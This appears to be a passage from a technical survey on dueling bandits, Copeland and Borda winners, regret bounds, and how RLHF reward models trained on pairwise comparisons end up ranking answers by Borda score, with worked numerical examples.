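When judges can also answer "indifferent", Bengs and colleagues let the most common of the three answers decide the pair. If that answer is "indifferent", each option gets half a point. This can produce a different Copeland score from the usual one. For example, if 30% of judges prefer i, 25% prefer j and 45% are indifferent, each option gets half a point. If the indifferent judges tossed a coin instead, i would win 52.5% of comparisons and get the full point. We need to choose between these definitions before collecting data.

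The POCOWISTA algorithm tracks each option's current score and its potential score, which is what it would have if it won all its remaining pairs. In each round, it picks the option with the highest potential score and repeatedly compares it with the untested rival that has the most points, until the most common answer is clear. It stops when one option has at least as many points as any other option could still reach.

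The algorithm uses the two most common answers to decide when an answer is clear. It starts by treating every split between them as equally likely and stops once the data make an even split sufficiently implausible. With ten options and δ = 0.05, fifteen identical answers in a row are enough. If the two most common answers are equally frequent in the population, the algorithm may never reach a decision.

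In the five-option example, without noise and with ties in the algorithm's choices broken alphabetically, POCOWISTA picks A after comparing six of the ten pairs. By the calculation in the previous section, skipping the other four saves only about 670 of the 21,400 comparisons, because their margins are all at least 0.10.

Bengs and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, their algorithm needs at most about log K times as many comparisons as the best possible algorithm, where K is the number of options. The best possible number is on the order of K²/h² if every pair's most common answer leads the next by more than h. In simulations with 20 options, their algorithm needed roughly a tenth as many comparisons as two earlier methods and never picked a wrong winner. The simulations used ordinary two-way comparisons, so they didn't test how well it handles indifference.

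A second version assumes that preferences are transitive. If A beats B and B beats C, it counts a win for A over C without comparing them, which reduces the worst case to on the order of K log K. This version also made no errors in the simulations, although the matrices were not necessarily transitive. But it fails on the five-option matrix. After A beats B, C and D and then loses to E, it counts E as beating all four and selects E as the winner. E actually loses to C and D, so its Copeland score is only 2.

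### Which matrices are easy for each score

The Borda winner is easy to find when it is far ahead on average, and the Copeland winner is easy to find when margins are large and it rarely loses. The table compares three matrices with 101 options, showing the sum of 1/g² over the losing options for Borda and the sum of 1/m² over the pairs the search has to decide for Copeland. Both sums leave out constants and the factor that depends on δ, so only large differences are meaningful.

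| Matrix | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| There is a true order, and the better option always wins 60% of the time. | 409,000 | 52,000 |
| One T-shirt design beats each rival 51% of the time, and another always beats everything except that design. | 400 | 1,000,000 |
| Each option in a circle beats the next 50 with probability 0.60, except that one option beats its 50 with probability 0.90. | 4,400 | 500,000 |

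In the circle, every majority is clear and one option is well ahead on average, but all the options tie under Copeland. Confirming the tie requires comparing nearly every pair.

If two options are exactly evenly matched, the search for a Copeland winner may never finish. The search for a Borda winner has this problem only when options tie for the highest Borda score.

Borda also has an advantage when we ask voters for parts of their rankings instead of single comparisons. In *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, Shah and Yu (2026) study algorithms that can ask any voter for their next favorite option. They measure the ratio of the number of questions asked to the smallest number that would have been enough in hindsight. For Borda, their algorithm keeps this ratio to at most order √K. For Copeland and every other Condorcet rule, every algorithm's worst-case ratio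 grows in proportion to K, so none improves on asking for complete rankings by more than a constant factor.

One method for finding the Borda winner asks every voter for a first choice, then a second, and so on, but stops asking voters once they have named every option that can still win. Suppose all voters but one put a and b in the first two places, half of them in each order, and the last voter ranks both near the bottom. After everyone has answered two questions, only the last voter's ranking can decide between a and b, so the method asks only that voter further questions.

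## Learning while every poor comparison has a cost

The methods in the previous section count every comparison equally. That is reasonable with paid raters, but not when a search engine learns from its own users. Each comparison then shows a user a page that mixes two rankers' results, and the page is poor if both rankers are poor. The aim is therefore to minimize the regret, which is the total loss over all T comparisons, rather than to name the winner quickly.

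In this setting an algorithm may also compare an option with itself. It learns nothing from the result, but the user sees only that option. Once the algorithm is confident that it has found the winner, it can compare that option with itself from then on, and if it is right, regret stops growing.

### Copeland regret and Borda regret

The regret of comparing i with j is the average amount by which the two options fall short of the best score:

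Copeland regret = (highest Copeland score − (C(i) + C(j))/2) / (K − 1)

Borda regret = highest Borda score − (B(i) + B(j))/2

Some papers add the two shortfalls instead of averaging them, which doubles every figure. In the five-option example, where A is the Copeland winner and B is the Borda winner, the costs are:

| Comparison | Copeland regret | Borda regret |
|---|---|---|
| **A with A** | 0 | 0.190 |
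| **B with B** | 0.250 | 0 |
| **A with B** | 0.125 | 0.095 |
| **Two random options, on average** | 0.250 | 0.140 |

The columns have different units. A Copeland regret of 0.25 means the share of rivals the options beat is 25 percentage points lower than the winner's. A Borda regret of 0.19 means the options are 19 percentage points less likely than the winner to beat a random rival.

Both formulas count the regret from both options in a comparison, which researchers call strong regret. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) studies weak regret, which counts only the regret from the better option. Weak regret makes sense if users can ignore the worse option, for example when they see two answers side by side and use the one they like. If a bad option spoils the whole page, strong regret is the better measure. The rest of this section uses strong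 regret unless otherwise noted.

### Copeland Confidence Bound

Zoghi and colleagues designed an algorithm called Copeland Confidence Bound to keep Copeland regret low. It keeps an upper and a lower estimate of every p(i,j). If i has won a share q of its n comparisons with j, and there have been t comparisons in total, the estimates are

q ± √(α ln t / n),

where α is a constant above one half. The gap between them slowly widens for pairs that the algorithm leaves alone, so it sometimes returns to a pair that looked settled. Each round has four steps:

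1. For every option, count the rivals it might still beat, meaning those against which its upper estimate is at least one half. This is its optimistic Copeland score.
2. Choose a candidate from the options with the highest optimistic score.
3. Leave out the rivals that have already clearly beaten the candidate. From the rest, choose the one with the highest upper estimate of beating it.
4. Compare the two and update the estimates.

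Step 2 gives every option that could be the winner a chance to be the candidate, and step 3 picks the opponent most likely to show that the candidate isn't the winner. The list of possible opponents includes the candidate itself, with an estimate of exactly one half. Once the results against every rival are clear, the candidate ranks first on that list, and the algorithm compares it with itself.

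In the five-option example, the algorithm settles the pairs with large margins first. If the only unsettled pairs are the five with margins of 0.05 or less, B could still beat all four rivals, while no other option could beat more than three. The algorithm therefore picks B and compares it with A or E, the two options that actually beat it.

If the Copeland winner loses to L rivals, the algorithm can rule out any option for which it finds L + 1 clear defeats. It therefore keeps a list of L + 1 strong opponents for each option and often picks the option's next opponent from this list instead of from all K − 1 rivals. It estimates L as it goes and resets the lists if one of the recorded defeats turns out to be wrong.

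If no pair is tied and α is above 1, the expected regret is at most of order

(K² + (C + L) · K · ln T) / Δ².

Here K is the number of options, T is the number of comparisons, C is the number of Copeland winners, and L is the number of options that each winner loses to. Δ is the smallest margin in a set that includes both the margins between Copeland winners and other options and the margin of each non-winner's (L + 1)-th largest defeat. In the example, C and L are both 1 and Δ is 0.02.

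The L term comes from comparing weak options with their strong opponents, and the C term from comparing the winners with every other option. A near-tie between two weak options usually doesn't affect Δ. For the 136 search rankers, replacing Δ with the smallest margin between any two of them would make the bound 1,419 times as large.

The K² term doesn't grow with T, but it can dominate for a very long time. Zoghi and colleagues mention that Bing ran 200 experiments at once. With 200 options, K ln T exceeds K² only after more than 10^86 comparisons. Their second algorithm, Scalable Copeland Bandits, avoids this term. It divides the comparisons into longer and longer periods. In each period, it runs the solver from the previous section, then compares the winner with itself until the period ends. Its bound is of order K(L + log K) ln T divided by the square of the smallest margin of any pair.

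### Experiments with 5 and 500 options

Zoghi and colleagues tested the algorithms by simulating comparisons from fixed preference matrices. In the test with five search rankers and no Condorcet winner, Copeland Confidence Bound had the lowest regret of the six methods. The regret of Relative Upper Confidence Bound, which assumes a Condorcet winner, grew linearly in this test, as described in the first section.

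In the artificial 500-option matrix, three Copeland winners formed a cycle and each beat 498 of its 499 rivals, while the other options beat between 0 and 496. Scalable Copeland Bandits did much better than Copeland Confidence Bound. With both algorithms, regret rose steeply and then levelled off almost at once. Even when the candidate was already a Copeland winner, the algorithm could pair it with a very weak opponent, adding as much as 0.5 to the regret with each comparison. Regret stopped growing only when the algorithm was confident enough to compare the candidate with itself.

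In a third test, with a Condorcet winner, Copeland Confidence Bound did slightly better than Relative Upper Confidence Bound. Dropping the assumption of a Condorcet winner did not hurt performance, at least in this case. Scalable Copeland Bandits did much worse than both, so its advantage seems limited to long lists of options.

### The lowest possible Copeland regret

In *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem*, Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2016) worked out how low Copeland regret can be in the long run for a given matrix. They consider algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every matrix without ties. Before such an algorithm settles on A, it has to rule out every set of mistakes about pairwise majorities that could have made it miss a better option.

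Suppose a pair has been compared n times. The chance that the data make its majority look reversed is about e^(−n·d), where

d = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)),

or roughly 2m² for a small margin m. For several reversals at once, we add up n·d over the pairs. The chance has to fall to about 1/T, so for every dangerous set of reversals, the sum must reach ln T.

In the five-option example, if the algorithm were wrong only about A and B, B would be the true winner and the algorithm would miss it. Ruling out that mistake over a million comparisons takes about ln(1,000,000)/(2 · 0.02²), or 17,300, comparisons of that pair. B and E are just as close, but a mistake about them alone is harmless. If B actually beat E, B would only tie with A for first place, and comparing A with itself would still carry no penalty. The mistake matters only together with another one, such as a mistake about A and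 D. Making sure of A and D takes far fewer comparisons because their margin is 0.05, so the best algorithm never needs to settle B against E.

Copeland Confidence Bound does use comparisons to settle B against E, because it searches for two clear defeats of B. By the same formula, the lowest possible regret in this example is about 4,100 over a million comparisons, and settling B against E as well would more than double that figure.

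Komiyama and colleagues give an algorithm that matches the lower bound as T grows, provided the best way to divide the comparisons is unique. They also give a version that is easier to compute. For random sets of 16 search rankers, the number multiplying ln T averaged 670 for the best possible algorithm and 730 for the easier version, against 880,000 in the proven bound for Copeland Confidence Bound. These figures compare guarantees, and the difference was much smaller in simulations. With 16 rankers and no Condorcet winner, the easier version had less than a third of the regret of Copeland Confidence Bound. But they excluded matrices with any margin below 0.005 from that test, and those are the hard cases for Copeland.

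### Why Borda regret can grow like T^(2/3)

Comparing options with random rivals, the usual way to find the Borda winner, doesn't keep regret low, because the rivals are mediocre on average and the user sees them too. In the five-option example, each comparison of B with a random rival adds 0.0875 to the regret, even though B is the winner. An algorithm has to stop making these comparisons at some point, but it may have to incur a lot of regret to get information before then.

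*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) gives a simple preference matrix in which half of the options are good and half are poor. Options in the same half are evenly matched, and a good option beats a poor one with probability 0.9. The exception is one good option that beats each poor option with probability 0.9 + ε, which makes it the Borda winner by about ε/2.

Comparisons between good options are cheap but useless here, because they all come out even. The only way to find the winner is to compare good options with poor ones, at a cost of about 0.2 each time. The algorithm then has two choices:

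- It can look for the winner. This takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons for each good option, so the regret is of order K/ε².
- It can settle on any good option. It then probably loses about ε/2 on every comparison, so the regret is of order εT.

The worst case is where these are equal, at ε = (K/T)^(1/3). Both are then of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

An ordinary bandit problem is easier because testing a nearly optimal slot machine loses only about ε per play. The total loss from finding the best machine is then K/ε instead of K/ε², and balancing this against εT gives √(KT). Leaving out constants, with 10 options and a million comparisons, K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) is about 21,500 and √(KT) is about 3,200.

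The T^(2/3) rate arises in this example even though preferences stay fixed, but it requires the Borda winner's lead to shrink as T grows. If the lead is a fixed g, Saha and colleagues show that their algorithm has regret of order K · ln(KT)/g². It compares random pairs until one option is clearly ahead and then compares that option with itself.

The T^(2/3) rate also depends on counting regret for both options in each comparison. Weak Borda regret counts only the better of the two, so a poor opponent adds no regret as long as the other option is good. For weak regret, Hilgendorf proves a bound of order √(KT log K), even when preferences change.

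### When preferences change

Users' tastes can shift during a long experiment. Saha and colleagues let the preference matrix change from round to round, as long as the sequence is fixed in advance, and measure regret against the option with the highest total Borda score over all rounds. They chose Borda because this total always exists. Assuming the same Condorcet winner in every round would rule out many of the changes they want to study.

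Their algorithm gives each option i a probability q(i) and draws two options independently. If the first one drawn, i, beats the second, j, then i gets a credit of

1 / (K · q(i) · q(j)).

This is the same inverse-probability weighting as in the section on estimating the scores. On average, an option's credit in each round therefore equals its current Borda score, counting its comparison with itself as one half. Options with more total credit become more likely to be chosen, but every option keeps a small minimum probability in case its score rises later.

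The expected regret is at most 6 · (K ln K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), and the lower bound of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) from the fixed matrix applies here too. The upper bound is weak for short experiments. With 10 options and a million comparisons, it allows an average regret of 0.17 per comparison, which is worse than choosing pairs at random in the five-option example. With a billion comparisons, it allows 0.017.

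If the winner changes partway through, the single best option for the whole period may be a poor standard for measuring regret. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, measure regret against the current Borda winner. If the period splits into S phases, each with its own winner, the best possible regret rate is of order S^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Their algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors without knowing S, and it ignores changes too small to matter.

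The Borda algorithm of Akash and colleagues can handle both stable and changing preferences. It starts by assuming that preferences are stable and switches permanently to a more cautious method if the data contradict this. Its regret grows roughly like a power of log T if preferences are stable and the winner has a clear lead, and roughly like T^(2/3) otherwise.

### Using known features

Learning about every pair separately is impractical with thousands of films to recommend, but we may know each film's genre, director and actors. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes each pair by a list of d known numbers. It models the preference probability as an increasing function of a weighted sum of these numbers. The d weights are unknown but the same for every pair, so we also learn something about other films when we compare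 two.

Even with a fixed matrix, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order d^(2/3) · T^(2/3). The proof again uses good and poor options, and an algorithm can find the best good option only by comparing good options with poor ones. In an ordinary bandit problem, each exploratory choice adds less regret as we drop the bad options. Here the regret from each exploratory comparison doesn't shrink, because the comparison must include a poor option.

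Wu and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that explores and chooses in separate phases. It first compares a set of informative pairs, then estimates the weights and the Borda scores, and compares the apparent winner with itself in every remaining round. Its regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In a simulation with 128 options and a million comparisons, it had lower regret than methods that ignored the features. A standard bandit algorithm that compared each option it chose with a random rival had linear regret, as expected.

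Regret can grow more slowly with T if each option has its own features and its quality in a Bradley-Terry model is a weighted sum of them. Wu and colleagues point out that an existing algorithm achieves regret of order d√T in this case, up to logarithmic factors. But the Copeland and Borda winners are the same in this model, as explained earlier.

### The weighted Borda score

Suk and Agarwal connect Borda regret with Condorcet regret, which is the Condorcet winner's average margin over the two options compared. They give every option j a weight w(j), with the weights adding up to 1, and define the weighted Borda score of i as

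sum of w(j) · p(i,j) over all options j, including i itself.

With equal weights, the weighted Borda score is the Borda score averaged over all K options. If all the weight is on a Condorcet winner c, option i scores p(i,c), so c scores 1/2 and every other option scores less. Option i falls short of c by 1/2 − p(i,c), which is c's margin over i, so weighted Borda regret becomes Condorcet regret.

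We can see the change in the earlier example where A beats B and C with probability 0.55 each, and B beats C with probability 0.95. A is the Condorcet winner and B is the Borda winner. Put weight w on A and divide the rest equally between B and C. The scores are then

A: 0.50w + 0.55(1 − w)

B: 0.45w + 0.725(1 − w).

B leads until A's weight reaches 7/9, and A leads above that.

For a fixed matrix, the best worst-case rate is √(KT) for Condorcet regret and K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) for Borda regret. The weights also help explain this difference. If all the weight is on the Condorcet winner, the useful comparisons are those with the winner, which is also the best option to show. With equal weights, comparisons with poor options count as much as those with good ones, so an algorithm may have to show poor options to learn the scores.

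Nobody knows at the start which option should get all the weight, so Suk and Agarwal keep track of K sets of weights, each with all the weight on a different option. The framework doesn't cover the Copeland winner when there is no Condorcet winner, because whichever option gets all the weight, some rival beats it and gets a higher score.

### What the rates mean for the choice of score

It may seem that Copeland is easier to learn, because its regret grows like ln T and Borda's like T^(2/3). But these rates rest on different assumptions:

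| Target | Fixed matrix with clear gaps | Worst case for a given T |
|---|---|---|
| **Condorcet winner, if there is one** | ln T | √T |
| **Borda winner** | ln T | T^(2/3) |
| **Copeland winner** | ln T | T |

The bottom right entry is linear because Copeland scores are sensitive to close pairs. Saha and colleagues note that the Copeland winner can't be learned without assuming some minimum gap. In the five-option example, a million comparisons aren't enough to tell reliably whether p(A,B) is 0.5001, which makes A the winner, or 0.4999, which makes B the winner. A learner that settles on the wrong one loses 0.25 every time.

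Worst-case rates are also a poor guide to regret on a particular matrix. In the original five-option example, if we knew the size of the Borda gap, about 5,000 comparisons spread evenly over all pairs would identify B with a one-in-a-million chance of error. They would add about 700 in Borda regret, far below the worst case. The lowest possible Copeland regret over a million comparisons was about 4,100, though it is measured in different units.

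The rates measure how much regret an algorithm builds up while learning a target, not whether the target is the right one. An algorithm that settles on A has no further Copeland regret, but if we care about how often an option beats a random rival, it loses 0.19 on each comparison, or 190,000 over a million. Lower regret during learning could not make up for that loss. We should first choose the score using the considerations given earlier, such as whether a majority could overturn the decision, and then choose an algorithm.

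The rates are still useful for planning. If users will make only 10,000 comparisons, that isn't enough to settle a margin of 0.02 with much confidence, and an algorithm that looks for the Copeland winner may spend the whole experiment exploring. It may then be better to treat close pairs as ties. If paid raters have similar preferences to the users, they could also compare the options before launch, so that users never see the weak ones.

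## Reward models trained on comparisons rank by Borda score

Developers often tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see a prompt with two of the language model's answers and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a number u, so that the recorded choices are as likely as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior. Nobody has to choose a voting rule, but if people disagree, the reward model still has to put the answers in some order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under two conditions, the reward model ranks the answers by Borda score.

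### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

The two conditions are that every pair appears equally often in the data and that the model can give each option i any number u(i). Suppose the options are K answers to one prompt, and there is enough data that the observed shares equal the true p(i,j). The fitted model predicts that i beats j with probability σ(u(i) − u(j)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

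1. Maximizing the likelihood means minimizing a loss, which is the sum over all pairs of

   −p(i,j) · ln σ(u(i) − u(j)) − p(j,i) · ln σ(u(j) − u(i)).

2. The derivative of the loss with respect to u(i) is the sum of σ(u(i) − u(j)) − p(i,j) over all rivals j. At the minimum it is zero, so

   sum of σ(u(i) − u(j)) = sum of p(i,j) = (K − 1) · B(i).

   If i meets each rival once, the model therefore predicts the same average number of wins for i as the data show.

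3. Add 1/2 to both sides for i's comparison with itself. The left side is now F(u(i)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − u(j)) over all K options.

4. F is the same function for every option, and it is increasing. So u(i) is larger than u(k) exactly when B(i) is larger than B(k).

If some group of options always beats the rest, no finite numbers minimize the loss, because widening the gap between the groups always lowers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore also cover a version with a small penalty on large numbers. The penalty adds a multiple of t to F, and the sum still increases with t, so the options are again ranked by Borda score.

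According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation in step 2 goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. They assumed that the probabilities really came from a Bradley-Terry model. The proof above doesn't need this assumption, so it also covers matrices with cycles, such as the five-option example from earlier sections:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
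| **Average wins in one round** | 1.80 | 2.56 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| **Fitted number u** | −0.16 | 0.46 | −0.15 | −0.29 | 0.14 |

The model predicts every total correctly but gets individual pairs badly wrong. It predicts that A beats B 35% of the time, when the true figure is 52%, and that A beats E 43% of the time instead of 20%.

Black's rule uses Borda only when there is no Condorcet winner, but a reward model fitted this way ranks by Borda score even when there is one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colors by three votes to two, but red gets 7 Borda points to blue's 6, so the reward model puts red first.

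Halpern and colleagues prove a slightly more general version of the theorem, in which developers draw both answers in a pair independently from the same distribution. The reward model then ranks answers by their chance of beating an answer drawn from that distribution, so common answers count for more as opponents. When the language model itself generates the answers, the ones it produces most often count most.

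The last stage of training uses the rewards to adjust how likely the model is to give each answer. In the ideal case, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(s·u) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where s is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original probabilities is weaker. Answers with higher Borda scores gain more, although an answer that was initially very rare may remain rare. A large s also magnifies the effect of small gaps in reward. In the five-option example, s = 10 would multiply the odds of B against E by about 26.

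### A missing pair can change the winner

The equality between predicted and observed wins holds for any data set, as long as we count only the comparisons that took place. But if some pairs appear more often than others, the left side of the equation is a different function for each option, and the rest of the proof fails.

Suppose p(A,B) = 0.7, p(B,C) = 0.7 and p(C,A) = 0.6. The three options form a cycle, with Borda scores of 0.55 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.45 for C. The table shows the fitted rewards when all pairs appear equally often and when one pair is missing. Only the differences between rewards matter, so the middle option is always set to 0.

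| Data | u(A) | u(B) | u(C) | Prediction for the missing pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All pairs** | 0.13 | 0 | −0.13 | – |
| **No A–C** | 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 | A beats C 84% of the time (true figure 40%) |
| **No A–B** | −0.41 | 0.85 | 0 | B beats A 78% of the time (true figure 30%) |
| **No B–C** | 0 | −0.85 | 0.41 | C beats B 78% of the time (true figure 30%) |

With all pairs present, B wins one comparison per round on average, so u(B) lies halfway between u(A) and u(C). Let u(A) = x, u(B) = 0 and u(C) = −x. A's equation is then σ(x) + σ(2x) = 0.7 + 0.4, which gives x ≈ 0.134.

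When a pair is missing, the model can fit the other two exactly. Without A–C, σ(u(A) − u(B)) = 0.7, so A is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, ahead of B, and B is ahead of C by the same amount. Without A–B, B is 0.85 ahead of C, and C is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, ahead of A. Without B–C, C is 0.41 ahead of A, and A is 0.85 ahead of B. Any option can therefore come first, depending on which pair we leave out, and more data on the same two pairs would not change this.

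A pair doesn't have to be missing altogether. Suppose A–B appears w times as often as each of the other pairs, and let q be the predicted chance of beating C at the point where A and B have equal numbers. The equations for A and B are

w(0.5 − 0.7) + (q − 0.4) = 0 and w(0.5 − 0.3) + (q − 0.7) = 0.

Subtracting one from the other gives w = 0.75. If A–B appears less than three quarters as often as the other pairs, B ranks first. We can correct this by giving every pair the same total weight in the loss, but we can't reweight a pair that nobody compared.

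*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a cycle of three answers to make the same criticism, that the fitted reward depends on which comparisons the data set contains. Real data sets have far more gaps than this example, because a chatbot can give a practically unlimited number of answers to a prompt and people compare only a few of them. The Borda theorem therefore describes an ideal case, and an actual reward model's ranking also depends on which pairs people saw and on how the model generalizes to the rest.

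### Pooled preferences and average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues show when a fitted reward differs from the average value that people place on an answer. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who is choosing.

In one of their examples, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' comparisons. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose information about the grant lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Including it raises average utility by 3.2 points but wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score answers without it higher. Copeland would make the same choice, because most users prefer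 those answers.

The Borda order can also be wrong when every majority is right:

| | Utility | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.60 |
| **b** | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| **c** | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.25 |

If the 10% who value b at 1 are among those who value a at 0, then a beats both b and c with probability 0.6, and b beats c with probability 0.9. The majorities match the order of average utility, and a is the Condorcet winner. But the reward model ranks b first, because b beats c much more often than a does.

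This happens because a Borda score is an average of percentiles. We find the option's percentile among each person's utilities for all the options, counting its comparison with itself as one half, and then average over people. Someone who values a at 10 adds no more to a's score than someone who values it at 3.1, if both rank it in the same place. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be bad for a minority with a lot at stake, as with the Pell Grant, but that giving more weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

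They tested this on simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. An option numbered a is worth a to everyone if a is below 0.8. Otherwise, it is worth either 2a or 0, with equal probability. The average utility of every option is therefore a, which is highest at 1. But the Borda score is about 0.90 for options just below 0.8 and only 0.55 for the option at 1. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda scores.

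The two orders do agree, except under some unusual noise distributions, if hidden context only adds random noise to each option's utility and that noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. This assumption reasonably describes one judge whose answers vary, but not a population with conflicting interests.

Analyzing the same data differently cannot solve the problem in general because, as the T-shirt designs showed earlier, the same comparisons can fit very different average utilities. The distortion bounds given earlier limit the possible loss, but only under assumptions about how noisy people's choices are. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can provide enough information if preferences have a simple enough structure, and that response times may show how strongly people feel.

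Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied a case where the hidden context is the instruction given to raters. In their data set, some raters picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They had a language model relabel half of the comparisons using the opposite criterion, so that the prompt would no longer indicate which criterion applied. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for one trained on both.

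Their remedy was a model that predicts a range of possible utilities for each answer. Ranking them by the low end of this range penalizes answers that raters disagree about. In the better of two versions, this ranking reduced the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The experiment shows that pooling two criteria can be harmful, but it doesn't directly test the Borda theorem, because the models had to generalize from a small share of all pairs.

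### Do reward models respect majorities?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, consider three conditions that a reward model might have to meet:

- **Majority consistency:** an option that more than half of the people rank first gets the highest reward.
- **Condorcet consistency:** a Condorcet winner gets the highest reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majorities form a ranking without cycles, the rewards follow that ranking.

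The example with three colors violates all of them. The majorities rank blue first, then red, then green, but the rewards put red ahead of blue. As Liu and colleagues explain, some reward function can represent the majority order whenever there is no cycle. The Bradley-Terry fit is not guaranteed to produce that function.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the method works so well in practice, despite failing such basic conditions, because usually no more than one person labels each pair. Every recorded share is then 0 or 1, and they prove that the fitted model satisfies the Condorcet and pairwise majority conditions. An option that wins all its recorded comparisons always comes first, because raising its reward can only improve the fit. If every pair has one label, Borda and Copeland scores computed from those labels rank the options the same way, as explained earlier, and so do the rewards.

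But this result applies to the recorded labels, which may not match the majorities in the population. In the earlier example of ten T-shirt designs, c beats every rival with probability 0.51, while b loses narrowly to c and always beats the rest. If one random user labels each pair, c wins all nine of its comparisons in only about 0.2% of data sets, while b does so in 49%. If the labels have a Condorcet winner, the reward model will rank it first, but it will usually not be c, the Condorcet winner among users.

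When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the labels with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Each p(i,j) in the loss then becomes 0 or 1, so the sum in step 2 of the proof is the number of rivals that i beats, and the fitted order is the Copeland order. Three options in a cycle therefore all get the same reward.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers already take the majority label and treat disagreement as noise. Whether the resulting ranking is close to the population's Copeland order depends on the number of raters, because Copeland estimates from only a few comparisons per pair tend toward the Borda order. In the five-option example with three independent raters per pair, the Copeland winner A would average 1.75 wins and the Borda winner B 2.73.

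These may not be the right conditions for a chatbot. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that majority consistency has no clear equivalent for preference models, because their purpose is not to choose a single winner. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), Kim, Zhang and colleagues object to choosing a single winner at all. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, pure reward maximization and the von Neumann winner both always give the first answer. They want each answer's probability to be roughly proportional to the share of people who like it best, and their method has a setting that moves it from proportionality toward the Condorcet winner.

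*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that Borda-like training rewards broad acceptability, which may be one reason chatbots seem to give "the safe average" answer. This is plausible, but deliberate safety training could have the same effect, and the theorem doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Reward models that can't choose every number freely

The Borda theorem assumes that the model can give each option any reward. Real reward models calculate rewards from features of the answers, so changing one reward changes others too. In the simplest version, a pretrained language model turns each answer into a list of features, the reward is a weighted sum of them, and developers fit only the weights.

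Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that linear reward models can violate unanimity, which requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. This can happen under the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses, even if every pair appears equally often and each voter's preferences fit a linear reward. Borda and Copeland both satisfy unanimity.

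A small example, similar to those in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), shows how this happens. Each option has two features: a has (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.1, 0.1). The only voter gives the features weights of 0.5 and 1, so a is worth 0.5 to the voter, b is worth 0 and c is worth 0.05. If the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, the best Bradley-Terry fit has weights of about (1.00, 0.06), which give rewards of 1.00 for a, 0 for b and −0.09 for c. The model ranks b above c, although the voter prefers c.

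The fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature because that feature separates a from both b and c, and those two comparisons account for most of the possible reduction in the loss. Since b and c are so close together, misordering them adds little to the loss. With only one voter, this happens only with an explicit limit on the weights. With several voters who disagree, the loss itself penalizes large weights, because a large gap between two options adds a lot to the loss whenever someone prefers the lower one.

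Ge and colleagues also show that majority labels don't solve this problem. With linear rewards, any rule that uses only the majority result for each pair violates unanimity in some cases.

More flexible reward models can fail too. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, even with three voters and two features. Small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights can also violate unanimity. Under suitable assumptions, a linear reward satisfies unanimity if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. It can still violate pairwise majority consistency. Real answers are unlikely to be spread so evenly, but developers could select or reweight comparisons to get closer to this ideal.

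Richer features also can't remove a cycle. In the earlier example with three options, an exact fit would need score gaps of ln(0.7/0.3) from A to B, the same from B to C, and ln(0.6/0.4) from C to A. Gaps around a cycle must add up to zero, but these add up to 2.1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this argument to split a reward model's avoidable loss into a part from features too coarse to tell answers apart and a part from preferences that no single scale can fit. More features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they reveal cycles among answers that previously looked the same.

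In their experiments, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. But with unlimited data and an unrestricted scoring function, adding features can't make the best possible fit worse, because the model can leave them unused.

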